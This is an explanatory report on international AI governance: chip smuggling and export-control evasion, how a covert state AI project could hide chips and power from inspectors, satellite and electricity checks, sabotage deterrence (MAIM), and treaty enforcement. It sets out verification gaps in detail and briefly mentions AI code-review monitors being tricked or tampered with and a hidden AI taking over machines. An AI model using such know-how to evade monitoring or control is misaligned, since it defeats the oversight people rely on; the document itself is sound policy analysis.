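ASML and the Dutch government have little reason to cheat while they can still get a bill rewritten. ASML could lose its American suppliers if it cheated, and an exposed breach would ruin the government's standing in the next negotiation. A Chinese developer that wants Blackwell chips can't expect Congress to listen to its objections. For some years Nvidia's lobbying also served Chinese customers, because the company wanted to sell to them. They never controlled that lobbying, though it sometimes worked, as with the H20 and H200 decisions.

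Access to the rule-makers does not remove every motive to cheat. In the 1920s Germany secretly broke the Versailles limits while negotiating over them. Toshiba Machine, from an allied country that helped set the CoCom rules, still sold banned milling machines to the Soviet Union. A government or an industry can win a better rule by lobbying, but a single trader can make money immediately by ignoring the existing one. Lobbying is therefore a better substitute for evasion among states and large companies with reputations to protect than among small resellers.

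Lobbying can also make evasion easier if it weakens enforcement. The Times reported that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and the transfer to prosecutors may mean officials were taking the case more seriously.

Exposed evasion also damages honest lobbying. When Anthropic brought up smuggling in 2025, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". That November, Huang said the company had found "no diversion" to China. Senators quoted the remark back to him a year later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He replied that his statements had been truthful, given what Nvidia's investigations had found at the time. But Nvidia had argued against new rules partly by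 denying that there was a smuggling problem, and by December 2026 Huang had admitted that there was one.

The loss of trust affected companies with no part in the affair. Senator Pete Ricketts cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed when he called on Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking machines, although Megaspeed is accused of smuggling finished chips. ASML, which makes such machines, may lose Chinese sales partly because of the alleged smuggling.

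## Could a developer work in secret under an international ban?

A developer might carry on in secret if its own government signed an international ban on training more powerful AI. It would have much less chance of changing the ban than ASML and Nvidia have of changing export rules, since those companies can argue with the people who write the rules. No such ban exists, so the evidence comes from draft treaties, studies of how inspectors could check compliance, and a few estimates of how much a cheat could hide.

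How easily a developer could work in secret depends largely on who the developer is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers three possible violators: a government with a secret programme, a known AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups with little money. A company would have to hide its work from its own country's police, tax office and electricity supplier. A government could tell all of them to ignore its project, so a state project would be the hardest to catch.

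### What a covert project would need

An AI project hidden from those who enforce a ban needs the same things as any other AI project, and most of those things leave traces.

| Need | Trace | How the trace can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory, sales and shipping records | Records may be false, or stop at a reseller |
| Power and cooling | Electricity use, and equipment visible from above | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
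| Staff | Experts who change jobs, or who talk | Few of them may know what the project is for |
| Algorithms | Hardly any | Ideas are easy to copy, and many are public |
| Money | Very large purchases | A state can spread the cost over other budgets |

Scher thinks secret AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only obvious physical signs, and research needs relatively few chips.

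Estimates of how many people inspectors would have to watch vary widely. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. Scher's later paper suggests tens of thousands for AI research, within a range from the technical staff of the leading companies to every software engineer in the world. An intelligence service could track a few thousand people, but not every software engineer.

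The money would be harder to hide. At about $40,000 each, half a million H100s would cost $20 billion, not counting the buildings. Germany concealed a comparable burden on its budget in the 1930s, but it needed a dummy company and the cooperation of its central bank to do it.

### How many chips could a state keep back?

The most detailed published estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by a small group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. It describes "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China jointly limit AI development and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The forecasters call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the deal, the two governments would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect.

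The forecasters are 80% confident that a well-run Chinese diversion, begun a year before the deal, could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the share of chips the two governments could trace at 98.5%, which corresponds to the pessimistic end of the range.

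The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It also assumes only one year of preparation, but a government that expected a deal could start putting chips aside earlier. On the other hand, American officials might strongly suspect a project for years, as they did with Iran's, even without unambiguous evidence of it.

Public records can't yet trace many of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (These figures are probably in H100 equivalents, because the total matches Epoch AI's count in that unit.) Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million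 chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chip's location may not be. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the world's chips, although it did not look for small sites.

Governments could do better, since they can demand sales records and send inspectors. Cutting the 5% to 1.4% seems possible if both governments cooperate, but nobody has tried it.

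Smuggling gives a rough check on the estimate. Epoch AI's central figure for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of world compute, more than twice the top of the Plan A range. Both figures could still be right, because the scenario expects the world's stock to reach about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029, and those 660,000 smuggled chips would then be only 0.3% of it. The smugglers were also hiding chips from the US government, not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could declare them if it signed a deal. However, the smuggling happened while the United States was trying to prevent it.

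### A hidden stock of 500,000 chips

In the branch of the scenario where a covert project goes ahead, the forecasters assign it about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.25% of a world stock of 200 million. Their median estimate of what China could divert was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project.

Half a million chips would still use a lot of electricity. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 for the whole system. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb gives a lower figure of 100 megawatts. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that newer chips do four times as much work per watt.

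| Basis for the calculation | 500,000 H100s | The same compute with newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 350 MW | 88 MW |
| Whole site, lower figure | 500 MW | 125 MW |
| Whole site, higher figure | 750 MW | 188 MW |

Even 125 megawatts is more than twelve times the size at which a data centre reliably shows up in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100e in one place, let alone five times as many. Spreading the chips over many sites would make each site less visible, but it would require more staff and deliveries and slow down training. Efficiency gains would help a covert project only until the deal began, because afterwards it would have to keep using the chips it already had.

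Half a million chips are a small share of the world's total, but they could train very large models. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100e running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. At the same rate, 500,000 would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁷. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four limit the size of a training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. In 100 days, the hidden project could therefore perform nearly six times as many operations as the loosest limit allows, and 5,600 times as many as the strictest.

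Much smaller projects could matter too. By these figures, the roughly 2,000 chips behind DeepSeek's V3 would draw only two or three megawatts. A data centre that small can't be reliably identified in satellite images.

### How each layer of checking could fail

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: preventing banned uses of monitored chips, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limits get stricter, since inspectors doing the other two tasks know that the chips exist.

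**Chip accounting** should work well for new chips, because few companies make them or the memory and machines they require. If inspectors lost track of production, the governments could halt it entirely. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. Accounting is weaker for chips made before the deal, because investigators would rely on old records, some of them kept by the government they suspect.

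If all new chips are accounted for, the hidden stock can only shrink. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a training run on 500,000 chips would stop about every six minutes. Technicians can fix many of these faults by hand, but a covert project would have trouble getting replacement parts.

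**Satellite images** reveal data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one published test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image-classification program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e. It missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

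Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres draw roughly the same power day and night, although some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need access to the records, and a cheating government would control the companies that keep them.

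Unusual hiding places such as the seabed may be less of a worry. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be unlikely to choose the seabed over a site on land, mainly because the hardware needs constant hands-on repair during large training runs. Ships laying cables and lowering the equipment would also attract attention.

Inspection works best at sites that a government has declared. Under Article VII of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It*, an international agency would check declared sites continuously, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the operator's work. Some of the equipment for checking what chips are doing doesn't exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to develop. Until then, inspectors could use the cruder method of switching chips off and checking that they stay off.

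None of this helps with an undeclared building unless inspectors can go there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. A government that demands a search and finds nothing embarrasses itself and may reveal what its spies were watching. Such searches would also prove little, as they did in Iraq, because of what Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call an asymmetric burden of proof.

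**Interviews** with researchers and officials cost little and have a precedent in the same convention. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee them to prevent mistreatment, but this would also discourage honesty, since a scientist is unlikely to confess to a government's crime in front of one of its officials. Lie detectors don't solve the problem, because scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency use them on their staff.

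Scher thinks **whistleblowers and spies** are the best hope of finding a covert project. He suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also promise asylum to informants and their families. But informants may take many years to come forward, as they did in the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

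These methods look stronger in combination, since a project has to evade all of them every year. If the yearly chance of exposure were 10%, a project would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten years, and at 20% it would have about an 11% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real risk, which would vary from year to year. The methods are also less independent than they look, because a government that controls its power companies probably controls its airspace and borders too.

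Koopmanschap and Barten say that most of the proposals focus more on declared chips than on hidden ones. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help, which suggests the agencies can't yet do this well enough.

### Would a small project be too slow to matter?

Plan A doesn't require inspectors to find every chip. It argues that a covert project would have so little compute that the permitted developers would stay well ahead of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage.

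In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, so a secret project with 500,000 would have one chip for every 200 that permitted developers use for this work. Counting all permitted developers together is fair only because Plan A would make them publish their methods, so that each could use what the others had learned. Against a single developer with a tenth of the research compute, the secret project's disadvantage would be 20 to 1.

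The claim also depends on what the permitted developers do in the meantime. The AI Futures Project says that Plan A deliberately lets legal compute grow, because new chips would go only to monitored sites while new algorithms could reach everybody. Under a complete halt, permitted developers would not advance. The group told a reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry that a covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a larger one under his proposal. By 2040 the hidden project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be close to automating AI research. With that gain in efficiency, 500,000 chips would do the work of 5 million to 50 million.

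The reader had some good answers. Hidden chips would wear out, and the United States and China might both be too frightened of AI to cheat. He also thought espionage was more than 70% likely to uncover a secret project, and that a secret superintelligence would have fewer resources in a world without huge data centres and robot factories. The 70% is only his guess, but his last point identifies a real weakness in Plan A, which would fill the world with machines that a hidden AI might take over. The authors did not claim to have settled the question and called his proposal "plausibly as good or better".

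They are also fairly confident that someone would find the project, though less confident than they are that it would be slow. They expect better lie detectors and better ways to monitor AI to have removed nearly all doubt by 2040. This is optimistic about lie detection, which has long disappointed its supporters.

Another objection to the "too slow" claim is that running AI takes much less compute than training it. By one very uncertain estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half as many as an H100 performs on 8-bit numbers. If AI software became as efficient as a brain, 500,000 H100e could run about a million researchers of human ability. Software may never become that efficient, but the calculation shows that a ratio of chips could stop being a good measure of danger.

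### Leaked algorithms and scattered chips

Plan A's openness about research could directly help a covert project. Plan A accepts that if somebody published a fundamentally better method of building AI, hidden projects would have it at once and nobody could take it back. It proposes slowing the discovery of such methods and steering companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as a huge library of training exercises or software written around one company's hardware. A new model design is much easier to pass on because it can fit in a short paper.

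It isn't clear that regulators could tell in time whether a change had made a model more capable or just more pleasant to use. One critic in the discussion imagined an agency of 200 people trying to judge this for an Indian company's new dataset while other companies were already copying it. He doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and had more confidence in controlling chips. According to another participant, a member of the AI Futures team has since agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because openness alone would not discourage research enough.

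Another critic wanted the opposite policy, a ban on publishing advanced methods, with security clearances for researchers and foreign officials inside each laboratory. The reply was that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Both governments would also be constantly tempted to run any efficient secret algorithm they both knew, since either could do so without the other noticing. Although publishing methods helps people who cheat on a small scale, secrecy would leave the best methods with the two governments, which could cheat on the largest scale.

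Developers may also be able to train a model without a large data centre. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that researchers at Google DeepMind had cut the communication needed between distant training sites a hundredfold. It pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI by monitoring large data centres, and that training across distant sites breaks this assumption.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the largest successful distributed training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, even though it used specialized AI chips. *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could enlist in secret.

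This answer is convincing for phones, but less so for a state with several hidden clusters of AI chips connected by its own cables. The 0.1% figure describes what hobbyists and small companies have done with limited budgets, so a state could probably do better. Scher suggests that a treaty might also ban research into decentralised training, because it would weaken the inspections the treaty depends on.

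### Research that fits on one server

A ban on large training runs would still allow people to look for better algorithms on a few chips. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100 chips for about half of them. Eight H100s fit in one standard server. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor only clusters of 16 or more H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every 8-chip cluster in the world.

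The other half of the innovations needed more computing power. Developers also report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Other research that Scher cites found that the benefits of several of the most important improvements vary with scale. A secret group could therefore collect promising ideas on one server but would need a much larger cluster to learn which ones worked. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This could be consistent with Barnett's finding, because Barnett counted innovations and a few large ones may account for most of the progress.

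Scher lists 28 ways of enforcing a ban on research. One of the most useful would have inspectors check the code for every large training run on declared chips for methods that nobody had published or approved. A developer who had secretly found a better algorithm then couldn't use it on the largest clusters without exposing it. The check would have no effect on a state that also has a large hidden cluster.

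Other measures would apply to known AI companies. Inspectors could work inside them full-time, as American nuclear inspectors have at power stations since 1978. AI systems could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its trade secrets. This would work only if nobody had tricked or tampered with the AI. Companies could also register their research plans in advance, but that would mostly prevent accidents, since a company that intended to cheat would register a harmless plan.

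Criminalising the research might achieve more than any of these. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. He calls the figure speculative. It applies much better to companies and academics than to a state programme, whose scientists would be following government orders.

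Scher warns that governments could use these enforcement powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Fear of such abuse could provoke a backlash even in countries that had signed willingly. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to the regulation of addictive medicines, which burdens factories and pharmacies but leaves most people alone. The comparison works for chips, which come from a few factories, but not for a ban on research, which would put inspectors' software on scientists' computers.

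### A ban that starts late

All the methods that depend on people become less effective as AI systems take over AI research. Scher expects that AI may be doing much or all of the research by the time governments sign an agreement. A covert project would then need compute but hardly any human experts, so there would be fewer people to recruit or interview, and fewer who might defect. A state could start with a stolen copy of a capable model. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced government.

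The AI Futures Project accepts that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins when AI is already speeding up its own development. In its scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI can take over the work of programmers at AI companies. One author thinks the plan looks good with that timing and better with an earlier start.

Falling hardware prices would also make a ban harder to enforce if it started late or lasted a long time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of AI computing power falls by 30% a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about 3% as much after ten years. If a university's equipment could one day train a dangerous model, no inspection system could cover everyone able to do it. Plan A treats this as a reason to finish the work on safety within a decade or two.

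An early ban would therefore be much easier to verify, but governments have less reason to agree to one while the danger still looks speculative. Even in the scenario, which assumes unusually wise American leaders, Plan A stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. By then, a government that planned to cheat would have had several years to buy chips without inspectors counting them.

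## Would sabotage or an ultimatum stop a rival's AI project?

Treaty inspectors have no right to visit a state that never signed the treaty. Some strategists think governments would sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to superintelligence, and that the threat alone could stop anyone from trying. Others want treaty members to enforce their limits on states that haven't signed, by force as a last resort. No state is known to have attacked another's AI project for either reason, so the evidence consists of arguments and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

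### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore have reason to wreck the project before it was finished. Because the United States and China can both do this, neither could safely race for supremacy. The paper calls this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

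The threatened attacks escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on the project and then sabotage it secretly, for example through an insider or by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step would be to bomb data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The last would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

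Hendrycks and colleagues expect the stand-off to be stable mainly because data centres are easy to attack and expensive to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Its chips would be very hard to replace later, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To reduce the risk of accidents, they want governments to agree in advance which projects are threatening and how to respond, and to build large data centres away from cities.

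If the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states would probably be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even without a written doctrine. In their view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) turns that temptation into something more predictable.

### Would the stand-off be stable?

MAIM resembles Cold War nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, examines MAIM as deterrence by preventive sabotage. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state would attack first, based on its own estimate of how far a rival's project had progressed.

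An estimate of a rival's AI progress could easily be wrong. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one. Better algorithms are even harder to detect. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, so the size of a rival's data centres may be a poor guide to how good its models are.

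The forum essay *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The stand-off could break down because a state has reason to race if it thinks it can finish before anyone notices, and reason to strike now if it expects sabotage to become harder next year. But the essay overstates its case when it calls the idea "demonstrably false", because whether an equilibrium exists depends on how likely rivals are to detect a project and how likely their attacks are to work, and nobody knows either probability.

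### Enforcing a treaty on states that refuse to join

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants the United States and China to stop trying to build superhuman AI first, and then make everyone else stop. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with current methods. On that view, a single holdout could defeat the purpose of a treaty.

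The full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². By the figures in the previous section, about 90 H100s running for 100 days would reach the 10²⁴ limit. At the draft's estimate of chip prices, the chips would cost less than $3 million, which many universities could afford. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow.

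MIRI proposes starting with inducements for non-member states, such as access to members' supervised computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. States that still refused to join would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking machines, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Researchers who moved to such a state to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

Article XII of the draft covers "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, any member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must announce its target and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not annex territory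 or overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate. A council whose first members are the United States and China reviews the attack only afterwards.

The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article covers self-defence against an armed attack, and training an AI model is not one. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel had also justified as self-defence. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty also can't create duties for a state that has not consented to it. The limits would therefore be an imposed restriction for non-members, even if the members had agreed to them freely.

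Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would first have to give up or disable their large chip clusters, and they would still face attack if they later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these conditions go beyond any precedent they could readily find. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

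| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back | Any state seeking dominance through AI | Every state, including the United States and China |
| Who judges a breach | Each rival for itself | Any member, with a review afterwards |
| First response | Spying and secret sabotage | Sanctions and other diplomatic pressure |
| Last resort | Bombing data centres, then threats to other targets | Military strikes on AI hardware |

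Both proposals depend on the threat being believable. MIRI concedes that if members had their own chips and weren't sure they could stop an outsider's project, they might abandon the treaty and join the race. A threat against a small country without nuclear weapons is fairly easy to believe, but a threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States is much less believable because the attacker would risk nuclear war.

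### How threats could make a project harder to stop

A government that expects an attack will try to protect its project. It may divide its chips among several sites, or move them onto military bases or into a mountain, as Iran did with its centrifuges. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

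To use invented numbers, suppose a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, and secret sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it but carries risks equivalent to 5 units. Sabotage is worthwhile once the state thinks the project has more than a 10% chance of success (5 divided by half of 100). If better security cuts the saboteurs' chances to 10%, the threshold rises to 50%. Missiles might work 80% of the time, but if the risk of war is equivalent to 40 units, their threshold is also 50%. The state would wait longer before acting, but it would then have as much reason to use missiles as sabotage.

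Secret sabotage may not delay a rival's project for long either. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's centrifuges. By outside estimates it destroyed about 1,000 of them, and Iran replaced them within months. Repeating a damaged training run might be easier than replacing centrifuges, provided the developer noticed the damage and still had its chips.

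The threat of sabotage would also give the security services a reason to take control of AI projects. They would want to vet the staff, stop publications and restrict contact with foreigners. Safety researchers would then find it harder to compare findings with colleagues abroad. The secrecy would also make it harder for anyone inside to learn that the project was breaking a rule, as it did in the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

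Threats could also discredit people who already wanted their country to slow down, as sanctions can discredit a government's critics. But an ultimatum might help them, since they could argue that slowing down was safer than being bombed. The Allied ultimatum of May 1921 led the German government to ban most of the country's militias, but the army secretly replaced them.

Supporters of enforcement can reply that threats might delay a project even if they drove it into secrecy, because large sites are easy to spot and scattered chips train a model more slowly. This is a good argument if superintelligence requires enormous data centres, but a weaker one if a project small enough for a state to hide, perhaps 1% of the world's AI compute, would be enough.

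### Critch's warning about planning to use force

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the mathematician Andrew Critch argued that an AI company's intention to use force can make enemies long before the company acts on it. He was responding to the view that the first group to build safe, human-level AI should use it to shut down every other group by force, since one of them would otherwise build an unsafe system. Critch accepted that unsafe AI could cause human extinction and that the world could not let every project continue, but he denied that the first group therefore had to stop the others itself. He argued that before it had human-level AI, the group could show its earlier results to influential outsiders and help them write regulations.

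He also thought the plan would do harm from the start. A company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and would find it hard to work with anyone else. Former employees would talk, and competitors, fearing for their property and even their safety, would race harder and take more risks. If the company got a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them.

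One commenter replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone but had not compared them with the difficulty of getting governments to act together. He pointed out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though that danger was much easier to understand than the danger from AI. He thought a plan to act alone was more likely to succeed "by multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react, but gave no evidence for that figure. Another commenter doubted that destroying chips would achieve much, because governments would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild the factories.

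The argument applies only partly to states, which already spy on one another and have armies. Critch wanted humanity to have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an "irresponsible nation" developing AI unsafely, but he objected to AI companies planning to do it. But a government that ran a sabotage programme while racing to build superintelligence would be in much the same position as the company he described, and its rivals would have the same reasons to hurry.

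### Making attacks less useful

Some RAND researchers would rather make both sides less afraid of losing. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and warn against an all-out race driven by the belief that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. During the Cold War, submarines and protected missile silos reduced the incentive to strike first because enough weapons would survive to retaliate.

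Making data centres resilient conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only while they remain vulnerable. The disagreement is largely about how great and lasting an advantage the first superintelligence would give its owner. If it would let one state dominate the others within weeks, resilient data centres would protect the project that rivals feared most. If the leader's advantage would be temporary, a state could tolerate falling behind for a while and would have little reason to risk a war.

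### Do Chinese officials object to limits or to who sets them?

Hendrycks and colleagues can only guess how Beijing would respond to MAIM, but official Chinese texts about AI in general show what the government dislikes about American restrictions. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes both "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. It says all countries have an equal right to develop and use the technology. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

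The same initiative says that AI should remain under human control and calls for risk-based testing, so it doesn't reject every limit. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Chinese experts joined Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, in proposing "red lines" for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The scientists did not speak for their government, and a government can easily support safety in general while nobody is asking it to stop a particular project.

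A limit may look less like domination if it also binds the country imposing it, as the MIRI draft would by requiring American developers to stop too. Scher and colleagues say this would give up America's technological lead. A Chinese official could reasonably answer that it would preserve the lead, because everyone could keep using existing models and the United States has far more chips. That objection would apply to the limit no matter who proposed it.

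MAIM applies to both sides in principle, and *Against racing to AGI* treats it as a way of slowing both down. But TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes it as designed to "maintain strategic advantage" and "restrict the ambitions of rivals". Chinese officials who already believe that Washington wants to hold their country back would see those words as further evidence.

Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, compares it to a defensive alliance between former rivals facing a common danger. India or Brazil might see it as two countries coercing them instead of one. Under the draft, a short-notice inspection requires the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites, while a country without a seat on the council would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours.

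## When does an imposed restriction hold?

A government that faces a ban, an embargo or a threat of attack has to decide whether cheating is worth the risk. A simple model sets out what that decision depends on. The government evades the restriction if

(1 − p)G − pC − E > B

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the project before it succeeds, G is what the government gains from success, and C is the penalty if it gets caught. E is the cost of evasion, such as smugglers' premiums or hidden buildings, and B is the benefit of complying. If enforcers have the same chance h of finding the project each month, and the project takes T months, then p = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

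The values in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real case. Suppose G is 100, C is 50, E is 10 and B is 20, and enforcers have a 5% chance of finding the project each month.

| Length of the project | Chance of detection | Expected value of evading | Better choice (complying is worth 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 50 | Evade |
| 24 months | 71% | −16 | Comply |

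The two choices are equally good when the chance of detection is 47%, which a project reaches after about a year. To deter a six-month project, enforcers would have to double their monthly chance of detecting it to about 10%. Anything that shortens a secret AI project, such as a stolen model or a better algorithm, therefore makes detection less likely, as removing inspectors would.

The model also assumes that enforcers always act on what they find. If they act only half the time and otherwise let the project finish, the value of the 24-month project rises from −16 to 37, making evasion worthwhile again.

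### Adding a political gain from defiance

Domestic politics can change the result, depending on when leaders benefit from defiance. Suppose defiance is worth 40 to them at home. If they get this whether or not anyone catches them, perhaps because the army or a powerful industry wants the forbidden work, the value of the 24-month project rises to 24. That is just above the 20 they would get by complying, so they evade.

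If they get the 40 only after exposure, when the public rallies against the foreign power that punishes them, the value rises only to 12 and they still comply. They would stop complying only if the rally were worth more than 51, which is more than the whole penalty. In this example, a lobby that wants the project threatens the restriction more than a later public rally does.

Real governments don't calculate like this, because they rarely know the chance of detection and may not act as a single decision-maker. German officers, for example, began evading the Versailles limits without telling most ministers, so at first the decision depended on what the officers themselves stood to gain or lose.

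### Do sanctions work, and does anyone count them correctly?

The most cited evidence on economic pressure comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, first published in 1985. For the 1990 edition, they examined 115 sanctions cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, about a third. A later edition covers 174 cases.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 claimed successes and accepted only five, or 4% of the 115 cases. He argued that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, and that in eight there was no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded. He found six more were not economic sanctions, and the outcome of the last three was unclear.

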